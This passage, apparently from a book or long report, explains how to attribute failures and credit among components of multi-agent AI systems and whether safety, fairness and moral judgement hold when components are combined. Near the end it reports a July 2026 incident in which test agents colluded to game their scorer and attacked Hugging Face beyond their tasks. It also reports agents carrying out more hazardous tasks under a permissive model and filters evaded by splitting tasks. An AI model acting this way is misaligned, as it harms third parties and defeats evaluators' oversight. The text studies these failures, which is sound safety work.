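| One rejection is enough | Solver A | Checker 2 |
| Both checkers must reject it | Solver A | Checker 1 |

Under the first rule, the run can still succeed until Checker 2 accepts the draft. Under the second, Checker 1's approval already makes failure inevitable. The checkers made the same mistake in both cases, but the rule determines which one is responsible. If both must reject a draft to block it, correcting either checker alone wouldn't have saved the run, so neither made a decisive error.

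Omissions are also hard to assign to a step. In the failed login described earlier, the agent that knew the username format could have passed it on at any of its later turns. The earliest decisive error is the first turn when the agent could have done so, and the point of no return is the last. Sometimes no component was supposed to pass on the information or check the result, in which case the fault lies with the system's designer.

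A vote can fail without any decisive error. If five models all vote for a wrong answer, correcting one of them changes the vote to 4–1, and the answer is still wrong. By Zhang and colleagues' test, none of the five is responsible. If the votes arrive one at a time, the third wrong vote settles the result, but the order may be arbitrary.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by giving each cause a degree of responsibility:

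responsibility = 1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this one. In the 5–0 vote, two other models would have to change their votes to make it 3–2. Each remaining wrong vote would then be decisive, so N is 2 and each voter's share is 1/3. In a 3–2 vote for the wrong answer, each of the three wrong voters has a responsibility of 1, and the two who were right have none. In an 11–0 vote, each voter's share is 1/6.

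These shares need not add up to 1. A share of 1/3 means that a developer who starts with this component would have to correct at least three components, including this one, to change the result. Each checker has a responsibility of 1/2 for letting the invented date through if both must reject a draft to block it, and 1 if one rejection is enough. The solver has a responsibility of 1 in both cases, because a correct date would have prevented the failure.

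Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what the agent knew at the time. Blame is the agent's average responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

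A checker's degree of blame therefore depends on its inputs. Suppose it receives a draft without any source, and 2% of such drafts are wrong. If accepting a wrong draft would carry a responsibility of 1, the checker's degree of blame for accepting this one is 0.02, even if the draft turns out to be wrong. A developer could reasonably object that the checker had a search tool and should have used it. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same objection in the case of a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. Blame can be based either on what the doctor knew or on what the doctor should have known.

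Graded responsibility requires a model of how each component would have reacted to every relevant change. These reactions are simple to work out for a voting rule, but for a team of language models they are mostly unknown and partly random, so a developer would have to estimate the shares from many replays. The formula also treats all changes as equally easy, so correcting two careless voters counts the same as correcting two that would nearly always give the same wrong answer.

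### Naming several faulty components

Some methods can identify more than one faulty component. Aegis-Bench, a collection of more than 9,000 runs, allows several faulty components in each run and assigns them one or more of 14 kinds of error. Jiang and colleagues adapted ASCon to this benchmark by having the model estimate separately whether each component was at fault.

The researchers used the F1 score because counting only perfect answers would be too strict. F1 combines the share of named components that are actually at fault with the share of faulty components that are named. If three components are at fault and a method names four, two of them correctly, the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, and the F1 score is 0.57. On Aegis-Bench, ASCon scored 0.86 for naming the faulty components but only 0.32 for matching each one with the right kind of error. On Who&When, its score for naming components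 fell to 0.45, so it had as much trouble with unfamiliar systems as before.

Wang and colleagues still choose one step when several errors together cause a failure. If no single correction would prevent the failure, they choose the step whose correction would reduce it the most. This works for a report that improves with every correction, but not for a task with only one right answer, where correcting one of two errors may still leave the answer completely wrong.

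A developer can also add up verdicts over many runs. Across Magentic-One's 58 failures, all three of Zhang and colleagues' reading methods identified the web-browsing worker as the most frequent cause, as did the human experts. The methods were often wrong about individual runs, but their mistakes were scattered enough that the totals still showed the most frequent cause. More runs won't correct a systematic mistake, however. If a method tends to miss early planning errors, as Chen and colleagues' did with Magentic-One, it may keep attributing failures to the workers that carried out the bad plans. This could matter in systems like those in TraceElephant, where orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures.

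## How much does each component contribute on average?

A component that caused one wrong answer may work well on nearly every other task. A developer deciding what to improve next therefore needs to know each component's average effect over many tasks. There are four common ways to measure it:

| Measurement | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Runs the system without the component | What would be lost without it? |
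| Swap | Puts another model or program in its place | Would this replacement do better? |
| Correct output | Replaces the component's output with a correct one | How much could the system gain if the component made no mistakes? |
| Shapley value | Averages the effect of adding the component to every combination of the others | What is its share of the system's performance? |

Suppose the small question-answering system gets 80% of questions right. It might get 76% without its checker, 81% with a newer model as the checker, and 92% with a perfect checker. The present checker adds 4 points, replacing it with the newer model would add 1, and replacing it with a perfect checker would add 12. A component with a low removal score may still have an important job that it does badly.

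### Removal and the Shapley value

Let v(S) be the system's accuracy when only the components in the set S are working. If N is the full set, the removal score of component i is v(N) − v(N without i).

Suppose a system has two interchangeable solvers and reaches 60% accuracy with either one or both. Removing just one doesn't change the accuracy, so each has a removal score of zero. Removing both would lower accuracy by 60 points, but a developer looking only at the removal scores could conclude that neither solver matters.

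The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, avoids this problem. Imagine adding the components one at a time in a random order and recording how much accuracy rises with each. A component's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of components that doesn't include i. Here n is the total number of components, and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Whichever solver comes first adds 60 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 30.

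Removal can also give too much credit. Suppose a document retriever is worth nothing alone, a solver reaches 40% alone, and together they reach 80%. Removing the retriever costs 40 points and removing the solver costs 80. These scores add up to 120, more than the system's whole accuracy. The Shapley values come from the two possible orders:

| Order | Retriever adds | Solver adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever first | 0 | 80 |
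| Solver first | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 20 | 60 |

With two components and v(∅) = 0, the methods differ only in how much of the interaction they add to a component's accuracy alone. The interaction is I = v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone). The removal score adds all of I, and the Shapley value adds half. I is +40 for the retriever and solver, which depend on each other, and −60 for the two solvers, which duplicate each other.

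Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the full system's gain over having no components, but they aren't the right guide to every decision. For a developer who wants to save money by dropping one of the two solvers, the relevant figure is the removal score of zero.

### The cost, and what stands in for a missing part

Calculating exact Shapley values requires measuring the system's accuracy with all 2ⁿ combinations of its n components. This takes 16 tests for four components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty, whereas removing one component at a time takes only n + 1. A tester can instead add the components in randomly sampled orders and average the increase in accuracy from each one. If a component's increases have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 random orders give a standard error of about 2 points. Testing each combination on a limited number of tasks adds further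 error.

The tester must also decide what happens when a component is missing. A system without its router may not run. Without a checker, it could accept every draft, which would make the checker look modestly useful, or reject every draft, which would make it look indispensable. Many testers avoid this problem by putting a weaker model in the empty role, but the score then measures how much better the original component is than that model.

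Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, took this approach. They divided an agent's work into four modules: planning, reasoning, action, and reflection on failures. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, filled all four roles at first. For each of nine other models, they then tested all 16 combinations in which the new model took over some roles and Llama kept the rest. The benchmark, CapaBench, has more than 1,500 tasks. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Shapley values in percentage points:

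| Task | Llama in all roles | Claude in all roles | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 26.3% | 32.4% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 |
| Travel routes | 58.7% | 71.9% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Ordering tickets | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Theorem proving | 5.5% | 85.3% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 |
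| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 92.6% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |

The action module accounts for most of the gain in theorem proving and very little of it in operating-system tasks, where reasoning matters most. Averaging over all seven kinds of task would hide this difference, and a different mix of tasks would change the average. The low values for reflection show only that Claude was little better at it than Llama in this system, not that reflection is useless.

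Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of Llama to see how much the choice of stand-in mattered. For each module, they ranked the models by Shapley value and checked how often a pair of models kept the same order. The order stayed the same for 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Random rankings would agree on about half the pairs, so the reflection rankings were only slightly more consistent than chance. The paper gives an overall consistency of 85%, but the four figures average 77%.

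Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to choose a combination of models for each of the seven kinds of task. These combinations beat the best single model on four, by 1.5 to 5.8 points, and tied with it on two. On the seventh, mathematics, the chosen combination scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5 32B in all four roles scored 86.6%, possibly because the 16 tests paired each model only with itself and Llama, so they couldn't show how well a planner from one company works with an action module from another. The paper's published version, *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (2026), calls the players "component upgrades", which more accurately describes what the values measure.

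### Different changes give different rankings

Removing, swapping and improving components can each identify a different one as the most important. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods on four benchmarks, using teams of four to six agents running GPT-5.4. The researchers removed agents, replaced their model with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, or gave them automatically improved prompts.

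In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents gave much of the credit to the orchestrator, because little works without it. Swapping their models spread the credit more evenly. In the *Minecraft* planning tasks, removal scored 0.58 and swapping scored 0.93 on a scale from 0, where one agent gets all the credit, to 1, where all agents get equal shares.

The difference affects which agent a developer should work on. When Lu and colleagues used removal-based Shapley values to choose one agent for a better prompt, average success was 44.2%. When they chose the agent by measuring the effect of the better prompts themselves, average success was 48.0% if they changed one prompt at a time and 49.1% if they calculated Shapley values. Changing one prompt at a time used 79% fewer tokens than the Shapley calculation.

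The method that uses fewer tokens often gives rankings similar to those from the Shapley values. Across the different kinds of change, its rank correlation with them averaged 0.66 to 0.82, and it used between a twelfth and a half as many tokens. The correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50 on a set of office tasks, where two agents had the same job of handling customer records and email, much like the two interchangeable solvers.

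Some agents made a team worse. On the office tasks, removing the agent whose absence had helped most in earlier tests raised success by 3.5 points and reduced token use by 26.5%. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder web-research benchmark, removing even one agent lowered success. The researchers chose the agents on one set of tasks and measured the effect on another, so an agent's bad luck in the first set would not inflate the measured benefit of removing it.

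The rankings also depend on what the test measures. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a medical system in which models play roles such as triage, specialist and safety reviewer. They replaced GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 27B in one role at a time and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. Replacing the specialist's model slightly reduced accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

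### Correcting one part at a time

Swapping shows what an available model can do, but a developer may want to know whether building a better one would be worth the effort. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) answered this question by paying people to do the work of improved components.

They studied a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, such as "dog" or "running". A language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one. For 1,000 images, online workers corrected the list of words, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had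 workers rate the final captions:

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Visual detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Visual detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to start. The earlier components still limited how much the reranker could help, since 19.2% of the images had no good caption among the top ten.

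Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse. The drop of 0.7 points is only seven images and could be chance, but individual cases show how a correction can do harm. In one, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When the computer was removed from the list, the language model wrote a caption about a person instead, because it assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses. The original mistake had led to a better caption by chance. Correcting a regular mistake may also cause a new one if developers have tuned a later component to compensate for it.

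The corrections didn't make every component perfect. Workers could delete the language model's bad captions but not write better ones, so the gain of 1.5 points probably underestimates what a better language model could achieve. The detector's vocabulary had only 1,000 words and didn't include "guitar", so even a correct word list couldn't produce a good caption for a picture of a guitar. Nushi and colleagues also point out that perfect components may be impossible to build, so they suggest applying only some of the workers' corrections to simulate a more realistic improvement.

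The full procedure cost $1,850, including $900 for the language model. That is cheap compared with rebuilding three components to find out which one matters, but the procedure works only when people can read a component's output and produce a better one.

### Choosing a model for each component

Ten models can be assigned to six roles in a million ways. Swapping one model at a time and keeping each change that improves the whole system's score is a natural shortcut, but it can fail. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* shows how, using a system with two components. The first finds a numbered task in a table of 200, and the second solves it. The tasks look like "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where the comparison counts as 1 because it is true.

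Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right task but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro often picked the wrong task but solved the tasks perfectly. With Claude picking the task and Gemini solving it, the system answered every question correctly, compared with 30% for the best single model in both roles. But a search that started with GPT-4o mini in both roles got stuck, because replacing either copy alone didn't improve the final score. Replacing only the first copy with Claude would have shown no benefit, since the second copy would still have got the answer wrong.

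The paper's own method, LLMSelector, has a language model read each component's input and output and the correct final answer, then judge whether that component did its job. This lets LLMSelector keep a better first component even when the second isn't yet good enough to benefit from it. In this example, it needed to try 10 assignments, while a complete search would need 25.

LLMSelector is mathematically guaranteed to find the best assignment of models to roles if a better model for one role remains better whatever fills the other roles, and if improving one component never harms another. According to the paper, these conditions don't always hold, and they fail for the teddy-bear caption. The method may still work in such cases, but without the guarantee.

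The largest of the reported improvements, which range from 5% to 70%, come from two synthetic tests, including the table of arithmetic tasks. On the four established benchmarks, LLMSelector scored 5 to 9 points above the best single model. In one question from these tests, three copies of GPT-4o all gave the wrong answer, 8, and the debate that followed didn't correct it. When the solvers were GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini, they answered 8, 3 and −18, and the debaters, all GPT-4o, picked the correct answer, 3. A solver's value therefore depends on which other solvers the system already has.

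### Estimates that need fewer new runs

Because repeated runs take a lot of computation, some methods ask a language model to predict how a system would perform without a component. Lu and colleagues compared such predictions with actual removals in the *Minecraft* tasks. The predictions used about a fifth as many tokens, but they were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, usually because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5 mini did. For teams with an orchestrator, the predicted success rates were less accurate than assigning every combination of components the average success rate. The predictions still ranked the combinations fairly well if the workers communicated only through the orchestrator, but the ranking was close to random if the workers could also message each other.

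*CANTANTE* (2026) gives the judge more evidence by running the same task with different settings for the agents. The judge, a language model, compares the runs and gives each agent a credit from −1 to 1. The runs show how the outputs actually changed, but if several agents' settings changed at once, the credits still depend on a guess about which change mattered.

*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues) ranks agents by their influence on the final output, also using counterfactual changes. An agent can have a lot of influence without being beneficial, for example if it regularly turns right answers into wrong ones.

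Another approach scores agents from the run that took place. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the order of the steps and the dependencies between them to assign each agent a share in the observed output. The order matters because an agent can't improve a message that nobody has written yet. The ordinary Shapley value ignores this and averages over every order, including impossible ones. Because each score applies to one output, developers would have to average scores over many tasks before using them to guide a change to the whole system.

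The information that takes the least effort to obtain is already in the router. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) uses it in a method called BOHM, short for "Byproduct Of Hierarchical Metadata". BOHM is designed for systems in which one selector chooses a group of components and further selectors choose within the group. Suppose the first selector has learned to give a group of coding models a weight of 0.7, and the next divides this equally between two models. Each model then has a share of 0.35, and the shares add up correctly at both levels.

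These shares describe the router's preferences. According to the paper, BOHM is not meant to reproduce a Shapley value or measure a component's intrinsic importance. A router that has learned to prefer a poor model will give it a large share, and only a removal or swap test would show that another model could do better. A disagreement between the shares and the test results can therefore help a developer find a badly trained router.

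### When people are components

The same tests apply to systems that include people. Since 2018, David Kelley and colleagues have described a "mediated artificial superintelligence", or mASI, in which people help software produce its answers. One version was called Uplift. Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a "Hive Mind" Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* quotes promotional material for the project that cites preliminary studies by Kelley as evidence that such systems "outperform human intellect across the board".

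By this account, the intelligence test compared a group of average people using mASI with a team of highly intelligent people who had trained together. The group with mASI did better. But the groups differed in their members as well as in the software, so the comparison doesn't show how well the mASI group would have done without it. They might have gained just as much from pooling their answers with a simple vote.

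Suppose the group with mASI scored 80% and the software alone would have scored 10%. If the same people could have reached 75% by voting, the Shapley values are 7.5 points for the software and 72.5 for the people. If they could have reached only 30%, the values are 30 points for the software and 50 for the people. The published comparison is compatible with either case.

Eric Holloway, a critic quoted by Mind Matters, suggests that people inside the system may have steered Uplift towards good answers or edited its answers, which would explain why it wrote more coherently than fully automated systems of the time. He also says it is very hard to work out what Uplift is, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to groups with and without the software, give both groups the same time and the same chance to share answers,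 and run the software without human help.

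## Do tests of the components predict how the whole behaves?

A component's effect on accuracy depends on the other components, and the same could be true of its effect on safety, fairness and moral judgement. Suppose that when developers test each model in a system alone, it refuses dangerous requests, treats similar people alike and gives acceptable answers to moral questions. If the whole system were certain to do the same, developers could approve models one at a time and combine them freely.

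A property is compositional if a system has it whenever all its components have it. Running entirely on a company's own computers is compositional, because a system does so if all its components do. Costing less than a euro per answer isn't compositional, because a system of ten components that cost 20 cents each costs two euros.

### Two safe components that are unsafe together

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that components that are each safe can form an unsafe system. The proof represents a system as a set of capabilities, A, and a list of rules, each stating that certain capabilities together produce another. The set of everything the system can reach, written cl(A), is found by adding to A the result of every rule whose requirements are met, and repeating until nothing new appears. The system is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

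The counterexample needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Two components that are each safe alone can produce a forbidden result together. For example, a company might forbid its assistant to send customer records to outsiders. One component can read the records but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read the records. Neither could leak the records alone, so each would pass a test for leaks, but the two together could send the records to an outsider.

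Two safe components can form an unsafe system only when some rule has more than one requirement. If every rule had a single requirement, the pair could reach only what one of them could already reach alone.

One counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often safe components combine into an unsafe system. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks for models that use tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Rules that require a combination of capabilities therefore seem to be common, but these runs were not safety failures. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known about the basic phenomenon for decades.

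The proof assumes that the components pool all their capabilities. In a real system, an orchestrator might never pass the customer records to the component that sends messages. Spera claims that better component design can't fix the problem. That is a little too strong, since a developer could remove one of the two capabilities, but the developer would have to look at the components together to know that this was necessary.

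*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with two families of agents, α₁, α₂, … and β₁, β₂, …. Each agent is safe on every input when it works alone, but the pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j. Developers therefore can't even have a list of components to combine at will that allows every safe pair and no unsafe ones. Since α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, the list would have to include all four, which would also allow the unsafe pair α₁ and β₁.

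The paper adds that a group of agents, viewed as a whole, is just a bigger agent. Testing the whole system therefore avoids the need to predict its behavior from tests of its components, but still has all the difficulties of testing a single agent.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into industrial disasters, which found that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. One of its examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The version in the new aircraft differed in important ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues consider good test results for an AI model necessary for safety, but not proof of it.

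### Fair components and an unfair system

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that fairness has the same problem. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires a decision rule to treat similar people similarly:

|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v).

Here pᵤ and pᵥ are the probabilities that people u and v get the positive outcome, and D(u, v) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different the two people are for the purpose of this decision.

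Suppose an employer and a grocery service compete for one advertising space on a website. Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so D is 0 for the employer's decision, and the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Their shopping habits differ, so D is 0.5 for the grocery service's decision, and the service bids for Anna with probability 0.6 and for Ben with probability 0.1. Both advertisers are fair by the definition.

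If the grocery service always outbids the employer, a person sees the job advertisement with probability

(1 − p)p′,

where p is the probability that the grocery service bids and p′ the probability that the employer does. This is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for Anna and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for Ben. Ben is more than twice as likely to see the job, although the employer treats them identically.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, some pair of fair advertisers will produce such a result. Not every pair does. If the grocery service had bid equally often for Anna and Ben, their chances of seeing the job would have stayed equal. Dwork and Ilvento also cite field research in which competition from other advertisers caused advertisements meant to be gender-neutral to reach men and women unevenly.

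Their remedy is to choose the advertiser first, with fixed probabilities that are the same for everyone, and only then let the chosen advertiser decide whether to bid. If both advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, Anna and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But the space stays empty more often. Ben's chance of seeing no advertisement rises from 18% to 55%.

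Fair decisions can also combine into an unfair result when only one success is needed. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of college admissions, where an applicant may care only about getting into at least one college. If one applicant has a 10% chance at each of ten colleges and another has a 5% chance at each, and the decisions are independent, their chances of at least one place are 65% and 40%, so a 5-point difference grows to 25 points. An AI system that sends a rejected application to several workers in turn would have the same effect.

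Unfair components can also make a fair system. If one classifier favours Anna and another favours Ben by the same amount, a system that picks between them by coin toss treats Anna and Ben equally. A component's fairness score can therefore make the whole system look fairer or less fair than it is.

### Moral judgements alone and in groups

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their judgements in groups. Six models considered moral dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, and rated how acceptable the harm was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgement, and then each gave a private rating.

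The groups found the harm more acceptable when the dilemma was personal, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Their judgments did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

Keshmirian and colleagues report the size of the shift as an estimate β. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale are e^β times as high in a group as alone. For personal dilemmas β was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. The table shows the estimates for each model, with the last column giving an illustration of their size:

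| Model | β | Odds multiplied by | If 30% of solo ratings are above a given point, share in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. The shifts differ so much between models that their ranking could change, so a developer can't test each model alone and apply the same correction to all of them.

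The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of further thought, because group members reconsidered their positions over six rounds, while a model on its own answered only once. The groups also contained only copies of one model, so the results don't show how a group of different models would behave.

The reasons for the shift are unclear. The paper reports that, across all the models, groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. But its estimates for five of the six individual models show the opposite. Five of the six estimates for the willingness to cause direct harm are positive, which fits the main result better.

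Philosophers disagree about these dilemmas, so a more accepting rating isn't necessarily worse. But a group of copies of a model gives different answers from the single model, which is a problem for a developer who approved the model because of its answers.

### Mixed groups and supervisors

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) tested mixed groups in *MAEBE*, using six small or inexpensive models from different companies. The models rated 90 moral statements from 1 to 7, for example whether people in a survival situation have a duty to share their food equally with a stranger. Each model answered alone, in a group of six copies of itself, and in a group with one copy of every model. The groups talked for four rounds. The instructions described each model as a member of a group even when it answered alone, so their wording can't explain the differences between solo and group answers.

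For most of the models, a group of copies answered differently from a single copy, often because the group moved towards one end of the scale. The mixed group was no easier to predict, since the average of the six solo scores didn't reliably predict its answers.

The researchers then added a supervisor, which spoke to each model separately, summarized the others' answers and tried to get the models to agree. To see whether the supervisor steered the group, they had a language model sort the reasons the models gave for their answers. These reasons did not consistently move towards those the supervisor's own model usually gave.

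Many members wrote that they had changed their answers to agree with the rest. Such peer pressure accounted for 28.5% of the reasons with the ordinary supervisor and 43.9% when the researchers told the supervisor to talk members out of their first answers. Flattering the supervisor accounted for only 0.3% in both cases. In groups without a supervisor, the share for peer pressure ranged from 0.2% for Gemini to 62.8% for Claude, and was 30.7% in the mixed group. Replacing one model could therefore change how easily a whole group conforms, but these figures describe the reasons the models wrote down, which may not be what changed their answers.

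The same study gives a reason to distrust the solo scores. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the answer scale, so a consistent model would have kept the same score. Most models' scores on causing harm shifted a lot, and some moved to the other side of neutral. A test this sensitive to wording would be a poor guide to how a model behaves in any new setting, with or without other models.

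Even a test of a group may not predict how a larger group behaves. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied populations of copies of one model. According to a university summary by Quadir, changing only the number of copies could strengthen a bias, reverse it, or create one that the single model didn't have. These populations are more loosely organized than a system that produces one answer, but developers who test a team of three models and then deploy a team of thirty could see similar effects.

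### Teams that do practical work

Rating dilemmas is quite different from what most products do. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 practical tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy proposing business solutions, and others as a software company building products. Anthropic, where most of the researchers work, defines an AI organization as a set of agents that have different roles, communicate, and pursue a common goal.

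The teams met their business goals better than single agents did but followed the rules for ethical behaviour less closely. The difference remained when the researchers excluded refusals, so refusals alone don't explain it. People who rated a sample of answers without knowing which came from teams also found it.

The transcripts suggest two causes. When a task was split up, the agent handling one part often overlooked an ethical limit that applied to the whole. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct those that didn't. Testing a single agent would have missed both problems, because a single agent handles the whole task and has no other agents to correct.

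A model's position in a team can matter as much as the model itself. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when working alone, but 61.2% when it took instructions from a more permissive model.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) suggests that such differences can arise even when no model behaves badly. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely and stay within their assigned roles. This usually helps keep them safe, but in a team it can leave no agent responsible for the safety of the whole. The paper also warns that a small difference between a team and a single agent on one task doesn't guarantee a small difference on another.

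### The incident at Hugging Face

The most serious evidence about joint behaviour comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large number of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of them found a way to communicate, and many of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models.

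By its count, about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on their shared message board quickly joined the attack. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they expected it to help the others.

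Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A reviewer who read only one of these runs might have seen an agent hurt its own chances for no clear reason, since the purpose is visible only in the messages between agents. Tests of isolated agents could not have shown this behaviour because those agents have no group to help.

But the problem lay partly in the individual agents. Many were already looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, usually because their tasks were impossible by mistake. Better tests of single agents on impossible tasks might therefore have given some warning of the incident.

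It is also uncertain how much the cooperation added. METR concludes that the agents probably could not have reached several of their milestones alone, but notes that some of the coordination may have distracted them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that sharing made the agents more capable, but cites an Anthropic experiment in which groups and single agents found similar numbers of security flaws per token. Part of the danger may simply have come from the enormous amount of computation.

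METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts because the transcripts were so long. The exact shares are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

Nobody had designed these agents as one system. A tester who checks components separately because they will run separately depends on them staying separate, and these agents did not. In Spera's terms, the agents' capabilities were combined, and nobody had checked the combination.

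### When guarantees carry over

A system can also be safer than its components, for example when a filter checks a worker's answers. If the worker produces a harmful answer to 2% of risky requests and the filter catches 95% of those answers, users receive a harmful answer to only 0.1% of risky requests.

This holds only if every answer passes through the filter and the filter, like the checkers discussed earlier, doesn't share the worker's blind spots. The harm must also be visible in what the filter reads. If an orchestrator divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, a filter that reads each part separately may approve them all. A filter that reads the original request and the combined result is more likely to catch the harm.

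A developer can also check the combination before running it. In Spera's model, the developer lists the capabilities of all the components and works out everything they can reach together. A computer can do this quickly, even for a large system. Writing down all the rules for how capabilities combine is harder, because a system with 100 capabilities has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might produce something new. A missing rule can make an unsafe combination look safe.

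Another approach, long established in software engineering, is to give every component an interface contract that states what it may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. When one component passes its output to a second, and the first's guarantee covers everything the second assumes, the second's guarantee holds for the two together. Suppose a document search guarantees that every passage it returns is from an approved source, and a solver guarantees that, given such passages, it cites one of them for every claim it makes. Then every claim in the answer cites an approved source.

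Language models meet such guarantees only most of the time, but the reasoning still gives a useful upper limit on failures. If the search breaks its guarantee in 2% of runs, and the solver breaks its own in 3% of the runs where its inputs are sound, at most 5% of answers violate the combined guarantee. This limit holds even if the errors are correlated, but it requires the developer to measure the 3% on inputs like those the search actually produces.

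Ordinary software can enforce some contracts completely. For example, a program can block every passage whose address is not on the approved list, though this sometimes leaves the solver with nothing to read. Contracts about meaning are much harder to enforce. A company could label its customer records as confidential and block all labelled text from leaving, but a model might repeat a customer's secret in its own words, without the label.

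Contracts also cover only the harms that somebody thought to write down. Spera points out that in the three-capability example neither component violates its contract. A contract could prevent the leak only if somebody had already noticed that reading records and sending messages are dangerous together.

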